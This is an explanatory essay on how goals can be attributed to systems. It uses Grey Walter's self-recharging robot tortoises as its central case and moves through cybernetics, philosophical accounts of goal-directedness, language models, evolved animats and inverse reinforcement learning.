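# How to attribute goals to a system: internal resource signals and observed behaviour

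## The question and a robot that recharges itself

Attributing a goal to a system means explaining what it does by naming a state that its activity works toward. People do this when they say that a robot vacuum cleaner is returning to its dock to recharge, or that a bacterium is swimming to reach more oxygen. A *goal* is a state that the system's activity tends toward, with the activity changing when reaching that state requires it to. Biologists, philosophers and engineers have argued since the 1940s about what evidence could support such claims and whether some of them are only a convenient way of talking.

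An observer can look at a system's behaviour and at what happens inside it. For energy, the inside often includes a *resource signal*, an internal variable such as battery voltage or blood sugar that carries information about a store the system depends on. When the signal drops and the system then heads for a source of energy, it seems natural to conclude that its goal is to replenish the store. Two robots from about 1950 are a good test of that conclusion because their circuit is simple enough to follow from end to end.

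### Walter's tortoises

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, built Elmer and Elsie, two three-wheeled machines with loose shells that he called tortoises. He built them between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949, according to The Grey Walter Online Archive. In 1951 his technician, W. J. "Bunny" Warren, built six more that were better made.

Owen Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, used Walter's papers and photographs to trace the idea to a wartime talk with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who was studying the aiming errors of air gunners at a time when goal-seeking missiles were much discussed. Walter listed goal-seeking among the animal attributes to imitate. He suspected that complicated behaviour depends more on how elements connect than on how many there are, and he used few parts. Margaret Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory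 Tortoises*, counts two valves (vacuum tubes), two relays and two motors, in effect a nervous system of two neurones.

One motor drove the front wheel and the other steered it. A photocell sat on the steering column, so it always pointed where the wheel was heading. The photocell fed the first valve, which amplified the signal and passed it to the second, which amplified it again. Each valve worked a relay, an electrically operated switch that sent current to the motors. A modest light was therefore enough to switch relay 2, while only a strong one could switch relay 1. The web page *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) traces the relays through each condition:

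- In the dark, relay 1 is on and relay 2 off. The driving motor runs at half speed and the steering motor at full speed, so the photocell sweeps round and the robot loops across the floor.
- In moderate light, relay 2 comes on as well. Steering stops, the driving motor goes to full speed, and the robot runs toward the light. It usually drifts off line, at which point relay 2 drops out and the sweep resumes until the photocell finds the light again.
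- In bright light, relay 1 goes off. Steering restarts at half speed with the driving motor still at full, and the robot veers away. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to his book *The Living Brain*, called this the "dazzle" state.
- On contact with an obstacle, the shell closes a switch that joins the amplifier's output to its input. The amplifier turns into an oscillator, the relays alternate about once a second, and the robot butts and turns until it is clear. Meanwhile it does not respond to light.

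The recharging scheme used what Holland calls a quirk of this circuit. Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp in a hutch. When the tortoise's battery was fresh, the lamp was bright enough to produce the dazzle state, so the tortoise swerved away before entering. As the battery ran down, the amplifier's gain (the factor by which it multiplies the signal) fell until the lamp no longer switched relay 1, and the tortoise ran right up to the lamp. The charging equipment held it still until the battery was full, then released it. The lamp now produced the dazzle state again, so the tortoise left the hutch.

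The falling gain should also have made the hutch lamp harder to detect from a distance. Brightness falls with the square of distance, as Walter noted, so if the amplifier responds in proportion to the light, losing three quarters of its gain lets the tortoise come to half its former distance from the lamp before it swerves. But gain also determines how far away relay 2 first reacts, so the same loss would cut the range at which the tortoise could detect the lamp by at least half.

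### Whether it ever recharged

Walter's robots probably did not recharge themselves reliably, and possibly never completed a whole cycle. Holland found no record of a complete success. Walter conceded in *The Living Brain* that the arrangement was far from perfect and that most of the machines, left to themselves, "would perish by the wayside". His appendix on the design and a set of operating notes from around 1960, which Holland prints, explain the responses to light and touch at length but do not cover recharging, though the notes are unfinished. After the lamp set the first hutch on fire, the replacement had a lamp, but Walter never fitted a new charging system.

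The film evidence is misleading. A 1950 BBC newsreel described Elsie as running home to her kennel when her batteries began to fail. Holland concludes that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to get the straight run into the hutch, and that part of the film runs at double speed. Walter's time-exposure photographs are better evidence. They show Elsie entering the hutch, once from the right and once from the left, with a candle on her back tracing the path. But the accompanying descriptions mention only a beam of light and a feeding hutch, not the charge of her battery. If the circuit worked as Walter intended, her battery must have been low, but if the dazzle response was out of adjustment, it could have been full and the track in the photograph would look the same.

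According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises*, nobody observed the low-battery effect in a restored tortoise from the 1951 batch, and nobody has reproduced it in replicas, though finer adjustment of the relay contacts and the right background light might produce it. The page also reprints K. H. Fletcher's rival explanation, published in 1951, that a weak battery supplies too little power to run the steering motor, so the tortoise fails to turn away. Perhaps Fletcher saw the effect and guessed at the cause. If he was right, modern motors could explain why the effect is missing in the two replicas that The Grey Walter Online Archive describes, but the restored tortoise did not show it either.

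### Four candidate goals

Suppose all the same that the scheme works as designed. An observer watches a tortoise wander about, shy away from the hutch several times, then go in, stay a while and come out again. At least four goals fit:

- reaching the light;
- reaching the hutch, as a place;
- restoring the battery's voltage;
- keeping itself running.

In Walter's room these occur together. The lamp is in the hutch, the charger is beside the lamp, charging raises the voltage, and the raised voltage keeps the motors turning. The evidence therefore fits several hypotheses equally well, which philosophers call *underdetermination*. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Samir Okasha regards this as the basic difficulty for any attempt to define goals by behaviour alone.

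It affects even the simplest of the four. One of Walter's photographs shows Elsie approaching a lamp and then circling it at a distance, and the accompanying text, probably his, describes this as a search for the best level of light. Holland points out that Elsie would have left the same track if she had drifted off line, as she ordinarily did, and then made her usual sweep. On that reading, she had no preferred level of light and was failing to reach the brightest point.

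With a voltmeter, the observer can see that the tortoise's entries into the hutch coincide with low charge. Without the readings, its habit of sometimes entering the hutch and sometimes avoiding it could be chance. The readings also make "reaching the light" look too crude as a description of its goal, since the tortoise responds differently to the same lamp.

But the reading does not justify the observer in attributing the goal of "restoring the voltage". In Walter's circuit, the voltage affects behaviour only through the gain. A worn valve or a dirty photocell could weaken the signal just as well, and would send a fully charged tortoise into the hutch. The circuit also cannot distinguish a lamp with a charger beside it from any other lamp, so a run-down tortoise would press up to a reading lamp and stay there until it stopped. Light is a *proxy* here, a cue that the system tracks in place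 of what an observer says it seeks. If Fletcher's explanation is correct, the voltmeter is tracking something closer to fatigue than to hunger, because the voltage predicts every entry but no part of the robot uses it as information.

Walter had seen the general problem before he built the machines. He worked out the ways in which two elements, A and B, could be connected, and concluded that observation alone can identify the cases where they act separately or side by side. To identify the cases where one drives the other, someone has to intervene in the system, "dissecting out the arrows" as he put it. For the tortoise, that would mean moving the lamp away from the charger or lowering the gain while the battery is full. Later researchers made the logic of such disturbance experiments into a formal test.

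### The parts of a feedback loop

Cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in animals and machines, offered a more exact way to ask what a system is regulating. *Goal-directedness* (Heylighen and Joslyn, Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001) uses the standard example of a room with a thermostat. A *sensor* measures the temperature T, and a *comparator* subtracts it from the *reference value* r, the setting on the dial, say 20 °C. When the difference, e = r − T, is above zero, an *effector*, the heater, comes on. If someone opens a window, T falls and e grows, so the heater runs until e returns to zero. Temperature is the *controlled variable*, the quantity that the control loop holds near its reference value by opposing whatever pushes it away.

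A system can return to the same state after a push without having a goal, as a marble does when it rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. According to Heylighen and Joslyn, a stable system settles back without effort, whereas a goal-directed one has to intervene actively to maintain a state that would otherwise not last, such as the warmth of a room in winter.

The tortoise's response to light fits this scheme reasonably well. Its photocell is the sensor and its motors are the effectors. The switching points of its two relays serve as both the reference value and the comparator, setting a range of brightness between too dim and too dazzling. Walter classed the approach and the swerve together as negative feedback, like the thermostat and the ball-cock in a cistern.

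Restoring the voltage is harder to attribute to the tortoise as a goal, because nothing in the driving and steering circuit stores a target voltage or compares the battery against one. As the battery runs down, the only effect is to raise the upper edge of the brightness band, so that it takes a stronger light to make the tortoise swerve. If the system includes the hutch, however, there is a loop in which the tortoise enters when its charge runs low, the charger fills the battery, and the tortoise leaves. That loop, if it ever ran, would keep the voltage within limits despite the steady drain of the motors. "Restoring the voltage" is therefore a fair description of the tortoise and hutch together, but a rather poor one of the tortoise alone.

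### Goal and function

Walter intended the robot's trip to the hutch to recharge its battery, so recharging is the trip's *function*. A thing's function is the effect for which someone designed it, or for which selection or training preserved it. Functions and goals often coincide. In Okasha's example of a bird's dance, "its function is to attract mates" and "its goal is to attract mates" make practically the same claim. But the two notions differ, because only activities and processes can have goals. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is.

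The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a behaviour's goal can differ from its function. His example was freshwater plankton, which change their depth during the day. The goal of this movement, he wrote, is to keep the light around them roughly constant, as one can find out with artificial lamps. Its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen varies with sunlight.

Okasha corrects the biology. Light is the main cue for the plankton's daily movement, but selection probably favoured the movement for another benefit linked to light level, such as avoiding predators. The correction doesn't undermine the distinction and arguably strengthens it, because the lamp experiment can correctly show what the plankton track even if a philosopher is wrong about how that benefits them.

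But he does not accept the other half of Wright's moral, that a function could be a later consequence of the goal. Suppose a behaviour achieves a goal g, which then causes a benefit c. If c helps the animal to survive, then so does g, and a biologist could just as well call g the function. The choice between them is partly a matter of convention. If the benefit is only a correlate of the goal, such as safety from predators, the goal and the function can't be treated as the same thing in this way.

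Elsie's lamp and charger are correlates of this kind, and the correlation was Walter's doing: he put them in the same hutch. Several of his photographs show her heading for candles, which charge nothing. (This does not refute a recharging goal that operates only on a low battery. Nobody recorded how full the battery was.)

### Three questions in one

Disputes over a machine like this tend to mix up three questions: whether it has a goal, what the goal is, and what has the goal.

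Appearances can mislead in both directions about whether a system has a goal. Walter described a robot tortoise moving toward a light through scattered small objects. It pushes them aside, wanders off and comes back, and after a while the objects sometimes seem to be arranged neatly against the wall. He attributed this to the interaction of simple reflexes, not to any tendency toward tidiness. Okasha takes seriously the possibility that much talk of goals in biology similarly projects purpose onto processes that only seem purposeful, and he cites psychological evidence that humans see purpose too readily from an early age.

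Someone who is convinced that the tortoise has a goal still has to say which of the four candidates it is. The light loop is a good reason to think that the tortoise's movements are regulated around something, but a much weaker reason to think that the goal is "charge" rather than "brightness within a band".

A separate question is whether a goal belongs to the whole robot or to one of its parts. When the shell strikes an obstacle, the amplifier stops responding to light, so the part that was tracking the light temporarily stops doing so. Yet the robot as a whole becomes more likely to reach the light, because it works its way round the obstacle. The whole can therefore have a goal at a time when the *subsystem*, the part one would have credited with that goal, does not. Okasha notes that people move freely from the goal of a behaviour to the goal of the organism, as from the goal of a swallow's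 flight south to the goal of the swallow, but that they cannot do the same with the goal of an internal process.

Heylighen and Joslyn hold that thermostats and automatic pilots are not autonomous, because their designers built in their primary goals, whereas natural selection built the goal of survival into living things. This claim is about where a goal came from and doesn't settle what has the goal now. A thermostat keeps the room at its setting even after the person who chose the setting has left the house.

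## Philosophical arguments over whether a goal lies in behaviour, mechanism or interpretation

Even if every factual question about Walter's tortoise were settled, philosophers would still disagree about what makes it true or false that the machine was trying to recharge. Some hold that a goal is a pattern in what a system does. Others place it inside the system, in a program or in a state that represents the outcome. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if treating it as a rational goal-seeker reliably predicts its behaviour. The disagreement affects what counts as evidence, since a voltmeter reading could be decisive if goals are internal but only a helpful clue if they are patterns of behaviour.

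### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study objects only by their inputs and outputs, not their internal structure. They called behaviour active when the object itself supplies the energy, and purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful, but not a clock, because its movement has no final condition, or a gun, because someone can just as well fire it at random.

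The torpedo differs from the gun in having negative feedback, which means that its distance from the target steers it. The account is attractive largely because it covers torpedoes, amoebas and cats without any guess about their minds. It also removes an old worry about purposes, that a future event would have to cause a present one, because the torpedo is steered by its error at each moment and not by the eventual hit.

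The paper does not fully follow its own behavioural programme, though. Rosenblueth and colleagues also wrote that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. Someone who lifts a glass of water selects the purpose, and the muscles follow. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition was vague enough to be "operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful.

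Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised the 1943 definitions as vague. The 1943 definition of behaviour covers any change of an object relative to its surroundings, so a perfectly still object "behaves" if other things move around it. He also noted that the definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which is not explained in the 1943 paper, and he took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, a car with a jammed accelerator that crashes into a tree would count as pursuing a goal, because it supplies its own energy and ends in a definite relation to the tree.

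Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, but the original paper could already exclude the car, since no signal from the tree corrects its course. Excluding the car this way makes purpose depend almost entirely on feedback. Yet Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves described purposeful acts that run without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is over before a signal from the eye could alter it.

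### Plasticity, persistence and the marble

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Ernest Nagel in 1977 tried to say more exactly which behaviour counts. They wanted one account for people, for organisms without intentions and for machines. Nagel called his the system-property view and, as Okasha reports, named two marks of a goal-directed system:

- *Plasticity*: the system can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points.
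- *Persistence*: it keeps to the goal despite disturbances, because internal adjustments compensate for them.

Nagel's example is the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90%. The kidneys pass more water after a person drinks a lot and less after heavy sweating.

The marble in its bowl also has both marks, so Nagel excluded it with a further condition borrowed from Sommerhoff, *orthogonality*, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently, so that the match between them does not simply follow from physical law. When someone pushes the marble up the side, its new position determines the force that brings it back. No such law connects the amount a person drinks to what the kidneys do. Hormones make that connection, and a disease can break it. Walter's tortoise also meets the condition, because an engineer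 could rewire the relays so that it fled from every lamp.

Even with this condition, the view has trouble with goals that do not exist. A salmon may swim toward the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up, and a robot vacuum cleaner may search for a dock that someone has carried out of the house. In both cases, nothing at the destination can send a signal. The 1943 paper describes a different kind of failure, in which the glass and the mouth both exist but the feedback is badly damped. A patient with damage to the cerebellum tries to bring a glass of water to the mouth, and the hand swings more and more wildly as it gets closer, until the water spills.

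A behaviourist can reply that the robot is looking for its dock because it *would* go there if someone put the dock back. Okasha allows that appealing to hypothetical behaviour may help, but thinks it better to abandon "the behaviourist pretence" and appeal directly to internal factors. Hypothetical behaviour is useful to an experimenter, who can put the dock in a different room and watch. It is less convincing as a definition of a goal, because some present feature of the robot presumably explains what it would do. If so, the goal is that feature, and the behaviour is evidence for it.

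Human beings pose a different problem for Nagel. People drop their goals, change them halfway, or give up after one failure, so persistence and plasticity describe their behaviour rather poorly. Yet almost everyone in the debate counted deliberate human action as goal-directed. Okasha suspects they did so because such action comes from a mental representation of the goal, whatever the pattern of behaviour.

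### Mayr's program

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr located goal-directedness in a system's mechanism. For him, a goal-directed process has an endpoint, at which it stops, and an evolved program that guides it there. Meiosis ends when it has produced germ cells with a single set of chromosomes, and the salmon's journey ends at its home stream. Mayr accepted that negative feedback makes such processes more accurate, but he thought the instructions that start them, not the feedback, make them goal-directed. He chiefly meant instructions in DNA, and he called a program "open" if learning can modify it and "closed" if not.

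This view explains how a salmon can have a dried-up stream as its goal. The program exists before the salmon sets out, and its instructions can specify a destination that is no longer there.

Nagel thought Mayr's test admitted too much, since the knee reflex is programmed and hardly anyone would say that it has a goal. He also thought that Mayr's way of excluding merely automatic processes would exclude the workings of a clock if applied consistently, and Mayr wanted to keep those. The cyberneticists had deliberately excluded clocks, so they and Mayr disagreed even about supposedly easy cases. Nagel's main complaint was that observers cannot see the program. They can watch a process and judge, reliably in his opinion, that it has a goal, so they must be judging by something else.

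Okasha answers that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how people find out that it is. His answer seems right. Physicians recognised infections by fever long before anyone had seen a bacterium, but they would have been wrong to conclude that an infection is a fever.

Mayr's program is harder to reconcile with genetics. The genome reacts continually to its surroundings, and whether a gene is active often depends on environmental triggers. It is therefore hard to maintain that instructions in the DNA initiate migration or courtship, and calling the program "open" does not help much. Okasha considers the program a metaphor at best.

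In a machine with software, the program is literal. An engineer can open a robot vacuum cleaner's code and may find the line that compares the charge with a threshold and starts the trip to the dock. Mayr's idea works best for such machines, although he was not mainly writing about them. By his criterion, the tortoise has no goal, because its circuit contains no such program.

### Wants, and states that resemble wants

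Andrew Woodfield argued in 1976 that the core idea of a goal is that of a person wanting something. People then extend the idea, he said, to any process that arises from an inner state sufficiently like a want. An absent goal is not a problem for this account either, because people can want things that do not exist.

Nagel objected that goals are also attributed to organisms that have no beliefs or intentions, to subsystems of organisms and to inanimate machines. Extending the idea of desire to these cases by analogy did not satisfy him. He regarded a tadpole's development into a frog as a plain case of a goal-directed process, but whatever in the tadpole's genetic material corresponds to the adult frog bears no useful resemblance to a desire.

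Okasha agrees about the tadpole, but concludes from it that the processes philosophers have classed together as goal-directed may share only the purpose that people project onto them. These processes include tissue repair, migration, writing an article and the running of an engine, and explaining one does not help explain the others. If projected purpose is all they share, Nagel was wrong to treat goal-directedness as a natural kind, a class that exists in nature regardless of how people classify things.

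Woodfield's defenders can use a weaker notion of representation. Cognitive scientists commonly attribute *sub-personal representations* to parts of an organism, meaning states that stand for something without anyone being conscious of them. A system could have an inner state that stands for the goal, compare it with how things are, and act to close the gap. Okasha thinks this is the most promising way to show that goals are objective, provided that the representation helps to cause the behaviour. He leaves open whether it could cover embryonic development. This approach also helps with the question of what *has* a goal, because a single circuit could meet the condition and we wouldn't have to suppose that it wants things.

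Clever behaviour is a poor guide to whether such a representation exists. *Portia* spiders hunt by making long detours, during which they lose sight of the prey. Experiments showed that the spider follows a rule of thumb, choosing its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view. The detours look planned, partly because the spiders seem to survey the ground before setting off.

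### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett started from how an observer predicts what a thing will do. The observer can use the laws of physics, or assume that the thing works as its designer intended. The observer can also adopt what Dennett called the *intentional stance*: treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, illustrates this with a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on just before it turns toward the kitchen. The observer attributes to it the beliefs that its battery is low and that the dock is in the kitchen, along with the desire to recharge, and so expects it to keep heading for the kitchen.

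Datteri reads this as a claim about useful fictions, in which the observer only treats the robot *as if* it had the desire. That fits some of what Dennett wrote, but he also called himself a mild realist. He said that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system that people can reliably predict in this way, and that whether they can is an objective matter. *Real Patterns* (1991) explains this objectivity by arguing that a pattern in data is real if some description of it is shorter than a point-by-point record and still predicts well, allowing for some errors. "It goes to the dock when it runs low" replaces a log of many thousands of wheel positions. Martians who could calculate the path of every atom in the house would not need that sentence, but the regularity it describes would still exist.

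The view explains why talk of goals works for salmon, chess computers and people, which share almost no machinery. It also changes what underdetermination implies. If "reaching the light" and "restoring the voltage" predicted the tortoise's behaviour equally well in every circumstance, a follower of Mayr would say that one of them might still be the correct goal, while Dennett was prepared to say that there may be no fact about which is correct.

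A thermostat qualifies on this view, though only weakly. Dennett was willing to credit it with perhaps half a dozen beliefs and desires, including that the room is too cold and should be warmer. But very little ties these states to temperature. The same mechanism, connected to other inputs and outputs, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so "too cold" is only one of many possible readings. Fewer readings would fit if the thermostat had more ways of sensing and changing temperature. Similarly, a robot that only follows a lamp could have almost any goal. If it also uses wall sockets, lies in the sun and slows down to save charge, its behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning energy.

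Critics object on practical grounds that a description's past success in predicting a system is little reason to trust it in circumstances nobody has tried. Someone who said the tortoise wanted charge would mispredict its behaviour once the lamp and the charger were in different places. Dennett could reply that the better description is the one that still predicts correctly after they are separated. But an observer usually needs to know something about the mechanism to tell in advance which description that is.

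### Block's lookup table

The best-known objection to Dennett comes from Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its answers. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. It would talk exactly like an intelligent person. Block thought it obvious that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. If he is right, behaviour cannot be what makes something a thinker, and the same argument would apply to goals.

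Dennett replied that Block's machine could not exist, because it would have to store too many conversations. If the judge can choose from a thousand sentences at each turn, ten turns give 10³⁰ conversations. Anything that does converse this well must produce its answers in a far more efficient way, so an observer can infer a good deal about its inner organisation from its performance. Block's argument needs the machine only to be conceivable, because he was attacking a definition of mind in terms of behaviour. The two arguments are compatible, and together they show that rich behaviour is strong evidence about a mind but does not constitute one.

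Dennett's reply is less helpful for a robot that recharges. Suppose the robot distinguishes a hundred levels of voltage and a hundred places in the house. A table with an instruction for each combination has 10,000 entries and fits on the cheapest chip, so no observer could rule it out by its size. The table becomes impossible only when behaviour depends on a long history. A table with an entry for every sequence of the last twenty readings of voltage and place would need 10⁸⁰ entries, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Dennett would presumably let the small table count as a weak case, like the thermostat, and Block's followers would say that allowing this is what is wrong with his view.

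### Desire without rationality, in robots

An observer who takes the intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to a system and assumes that it acts rationally on them. Datteri argues that an observer can do the first without the second. Such an observer might instead use a plain rule: if the robot wants to recharge and believes that the dock is in the kitchen, it turns toward the kitchen. For an ordinary trip, this observer makes the same prediction as one who assumes rationality. Their predictions differ if the robot also believes that there is a more powerful dock in the dining room, on the opposite side. A rational agent would presumably go to the dining room, but under the rule the robot still turns toward the kitchen.

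A researcher can also attribute a goal to a system without attributing a mental state to it. In what the psychologist John Anderson called rational analysis, a researcher specifies a goal, models the environment the system has access to, makes minimal assumptions about the system's computing limits, and derives the best behaviour under those conditions. None of these steps refers to a mental state. A thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room within a temperature range without desiring anything, which is close to how engineers use the word "goal". Anderson recognised that any behaviour is optimal for some goal, so the researcher needs outside constraints to choose among the possible goals.

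Experiments on how people see robots have mostly tested only whether people attribute beliefs and desires to them. In a 2007 study that Datteri reviews, Terada and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an intentional description of a motorised wheelchair when it reacted to events than when it moved in a fixed cycle. In a later questionnaire by Marchesi and colleagues, people see a humanoid robot in 34 everyday scenes and choose between two descriptions of each. Neither establishes whether people expected the robot to act rationally. Because these findings are about observers, they can show what prompts people to take the intentional stance, but not whether the stance correctly predicts the wheelchair's behaviour.

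Dennett made that harder to check by declining to define rationality. When asked what it was, he wrote "I don't say". Two people could therefore agree on everything a robot believes and wants and still disagree about what it will do next. Formal versions of the intentional stance have to define rationality before they can be used to infer a goal from recorded behaviour.

### Language models as a test case

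Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the idea that a language model is like a photocopier, passing on meanings that people put into the original text. But models also produce new names for things, and it is not clear what could give those names their reference. The puzzle has a simple solution if the models have intentions. According to *interpretationism*, a family of views that includes Dennett's, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it does explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this is a weak condition, which very simple creatures could meet and which does not imply consciousness, sentience or intelligence.

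*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a more concrete case. Park and colleagues built simulated characters controlled by a language model, and gave one an initial description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character talked to many others over the day, and a party gradually took shape. Without the goal, it is hard to connect those conversations or explain the party. The example supports *dispositionalism*, the view that a desire is a tendency to act in ways that would bring something about given what the agent observes. Interpretationists can use it equally well. However, the example is a favourable one, because the experimenters wrote the goal into the character's description.

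Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman argue that the goal in such a case belongs to the individual conversation. Different conversations with one model involve different personas, which may want different things, so Goldstein and Lederman think it is misguided to look for a single set of beliefs and desires behind them all. This is reasonable for an interpretationist, who would draw the boundaries of the agent wherever they make prediction easiest. Someone who locates goals in mechanism would ask why one network, with one set of connections, should count as so many agents.

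Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have internal representations and, separately, whether they have dispositions to act, rather than relying on interpretation alone. They argue that the models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation, including those that require information about the world and those that require the right causes. A network could meet these conditions and still have no goals, just as a map represents a town but has no goals, so the second question is also necessary. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think researchers have focused too much on the inside of networks. They consider attempts to match a network's internal states to beliefs and desires too fragile unless behaviour anchors them.

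### Two evolved brains that behave alike

These disputes lack an example of two systems with the same behaviour but different internal structures. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) provides one. Its animats are simulated creatures on a small grid, where blocks fall toward them one at a time, drifting left or right. An animat has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain consists of two sensors, two motors and at most four hidden elements, all on-off logic gates. The brains began with no connections, and fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations, with selection for the number of blocks handled correctly.

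Thirteen of the fifty lineages reached a perfect score, and six of these had evolved recurrent wiring (connections that form loops). Albantakis compares a recurrent brain, whose hidden elements feed back to each other, with a feedforward one, in which signals run only from the sensors toward the motors.

By Nagel's standard the two animats have the same goal, since each catches the right blocks from every starting position. Dennett would have to agree, because "it tries to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones" predicts both perfectly. Mayr's view seems to give the same answer, as genes specify the wiring and selection shaped them. The program is also open to inspection, since Albantakis knows every gate and can calculate every step, but she found no neat description of the strategy in it. One can say that an animat first determines a block's size and then follows it or moves away,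 but this description fits only some cases.

Nor is there much sign of a representation of the goal. To look for one, researchers can measure how much the brain's internal state M reveals about the environment E beyond what the sensors S already show at that moment:

R = H(E : M | S)

Here H is the information, in bits, that E and M share once S is known. A camera scores zero, however many pixels it has, because it only copies its input. Larger animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits in a similar task, less than the one bit needed to answer an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. R is a correlation, so a brain could carry the information without using it.

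Albantakis therefore asks whether the animat contains anything a goal could belong to. She counts information as intrinsic to a system only if the state of some mechanism within it constrains the system's possible past or future states. For example, if a gate switches on only when both its inputs are on, its being on leaves just one of four possible prior input states. Its being off leaves three, so it constrains its past much less. Φ measures how much of this constraint would be lost if the system were cut in two at its weakest point. It is zero for any purely feedforward network, because at least one part is always unconstrained by the rest. In the recurrent brain, the two hidden elements constrain each other, and Φ is above zero. She concludes that only the recurrent brain contains an entity with a boundary of its own, while the feedforward brain is a cascade of switches around which an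 observer may draw a boundary anywhere. On this view, a system's internal causal structure matters more than its behaviour.

She does not claim that the recurrent animat has goals. Its two hidden elements form at most three mechanisms, and she thinks a system would need an enormous number of mechanisms to have goals of its own. If the animats seem to intend to catch the blocks, that is because of how human observers work.

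The argument depends on integrated information theory, the theory of consciousness from which Φ comes, and that theory is heavily contested. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, and others objected to the letter. Albantakis also grants that a feedforward network with enough elements and time could in principle perform any task, so no behavioural test could confirm her verdict. One of her results holds even if the theory is rejected as an account of goals. In a harder version of the task, in which animats had to catch sizes 3 and 6 and avoid 4 and 5, evolution produced more integrated brains, apparently because loops provide memory with fewer parts. This is a good reason to expect integration in creatures that must be economical, but a weak reason to think that having a goal consists in integration. If it did, two robot vacuum cleaners could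 return to the dock on exactly the same occasions with only one of them even a candidate for having a goal of its own, and their owner could not tell which from the battery log or the route.

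## Inferring a goal from recorded behaviour

A battery log and a map of routes can help to show which goal best explains a robot vacuum cleaner's trips, though they may not show whether it has a goal of its own. Computer scientists have a formal method for finding such explanations, called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and a program works out how to collect the most reward. The inverse method starts from what an agent did and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible.

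### Many reward functions fit one record

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 for an agent that acts optimally in a known environment. The environment has a set of states, such as the places in a house, and a set of actions, each with known probabilities of leading from one state to another. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state. The agent discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it has to wait. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's basic theorem. A policy π is optimal for a list of rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

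(Pπ − Pₐ)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The tables Pπ and Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows its policy and when it takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γPπ)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each state onward. The inequality therefore means the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

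Suppose a robot can be in only two places, at its charger or in an empty corner, and at each step can stay or cross to the other. It always stays at the charger and leaves the corner. The inequality then requires only that the charger's reward be at least as high as the corner's. Rewards of 1 for the charger and 0 for the corner satisfy it, as do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0. If every state has the same reward, as in the last pair, every policy is optimal. A constant reward function therefore fits any behaviour, and no further observation can rule it out.

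A constant reward function fits any behaviour, and doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, never changes an optimal agent's choices. Amin and Singh treat both as problems of representation. Rescaling is harmless, like switching from dollars to cents, and an analyst can rule out the constant function by assuming that the agent cares about something. Ambiguity is more serious when two rewards fit equally well in the environment observed but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps.

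As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell preferred candidate rewards that make the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin and that are zero in most states. The recorded behaviour fits the rejected candidates equally well, so the single answer this rule gives depends on the analyst's preference for simple goals with a clear effect on behaviour.

### Changing the environment

An experimenter who can rearrange the environment can learn much more about an agent's goal. In Amin and Singh's maze, a second layout shows that y is rewarding in its own right. In a third, the agent prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, which gives some idea of how rewarding y is. If each step of delay cut a reward's value by 20%, for instance, y would have to be worth at least about 21% as much as x, because x is at least seven steps farther away and 0.8⁷ is about 0.21.

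In the extreme case, where the experimenter decides where every action leads, Amin and Singh need few experiments. The experimenter pairs off the states and lets the agent choose which member of each pair to stay in. One experiment covers all the pairs, so each experiment halves the candidates for the best state. Similar experiments find the worst. In every remaining state, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The probability of reaching the best state at which the agent switches gives the current state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 states and a precision of about 0.01, finding the best state, the worst state and the switching probabilities takes about seven experiments each, or about 21 in all.

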